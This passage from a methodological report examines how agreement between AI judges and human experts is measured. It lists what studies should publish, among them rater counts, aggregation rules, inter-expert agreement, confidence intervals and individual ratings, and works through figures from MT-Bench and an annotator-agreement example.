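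*Rating Roulette* also has a problem with its baseline. On MT-Bench, people had an accuracy of 82.7% and Qwen 71.9%, but accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote. Each person's own vote probably counted towards that majority, as it did in the upper bound that Zheng and colleagues calculated. The alphas are a fairer comparison, and by that measure Qwen was only slightly behind people, at 0.43 against 0.48.

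### What a reader needs to interpret an agreement figure

These gaps suggest what a study should publish alongside a judge's agreement with experts:

- The experts' qualifications and any role in the study, because different groups of raters can apply different standards, as SummEval's experts and crowdworkers did.
- The number of experts who rated each item, because a study with hundreds of experts may have only two ratings per item.
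- The rule for combining ratings into one label, and whether the experts conferred, because a judge usually agrees more closely with a pooled label than with one expert.
- How often the experts and the judge used each label, because a judge that passes everything can have a high match rate when most answers are good.
- The experts' agreement with one another on the same items and the same statistic, because a judge's correlation of 0.45, as on one quality in *AppellateGen*, may be better or worse than an expert's.
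- Confidence intervals for the judge, the experts and the difference between them, because a gap of several points can easily be due to chance in a sample of 50 answers.
- The judge's exact model, prompt, settings and agreement with itself, because a low score may come from random variation that repeated runs would reduce.
- Every individual rating, with an anonymous code for each expert, because readers can then calculate a matched baseline that the study left out.

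Individual ratings are the most useful thing for a study to report, because readers can use them to calculate the label frequencies, the agreement between experts and the confidence intervals. He and colleagues needed individual ratings to show that AI judges' apparent lead over people came from unmatched baselines and selection.

Even a short table of agreement rates for each rater can reveal differences that are lost in an average. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test of question answering over intelligence reports, lists how often the other two annotators agreed with each of its three annotators: 78%, 69% and 79%. If all three rated the same items, the first and third agreed 88% of the time, while the second agreed with the first 68% of the time and with the third 70%. The average over the three pairs is 75%. A judge that matched every annotator 75% of the time would look as good as a typical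 annotator, but its agreement would be 13 points lower than that between the first and third annotators, who shared a standard.
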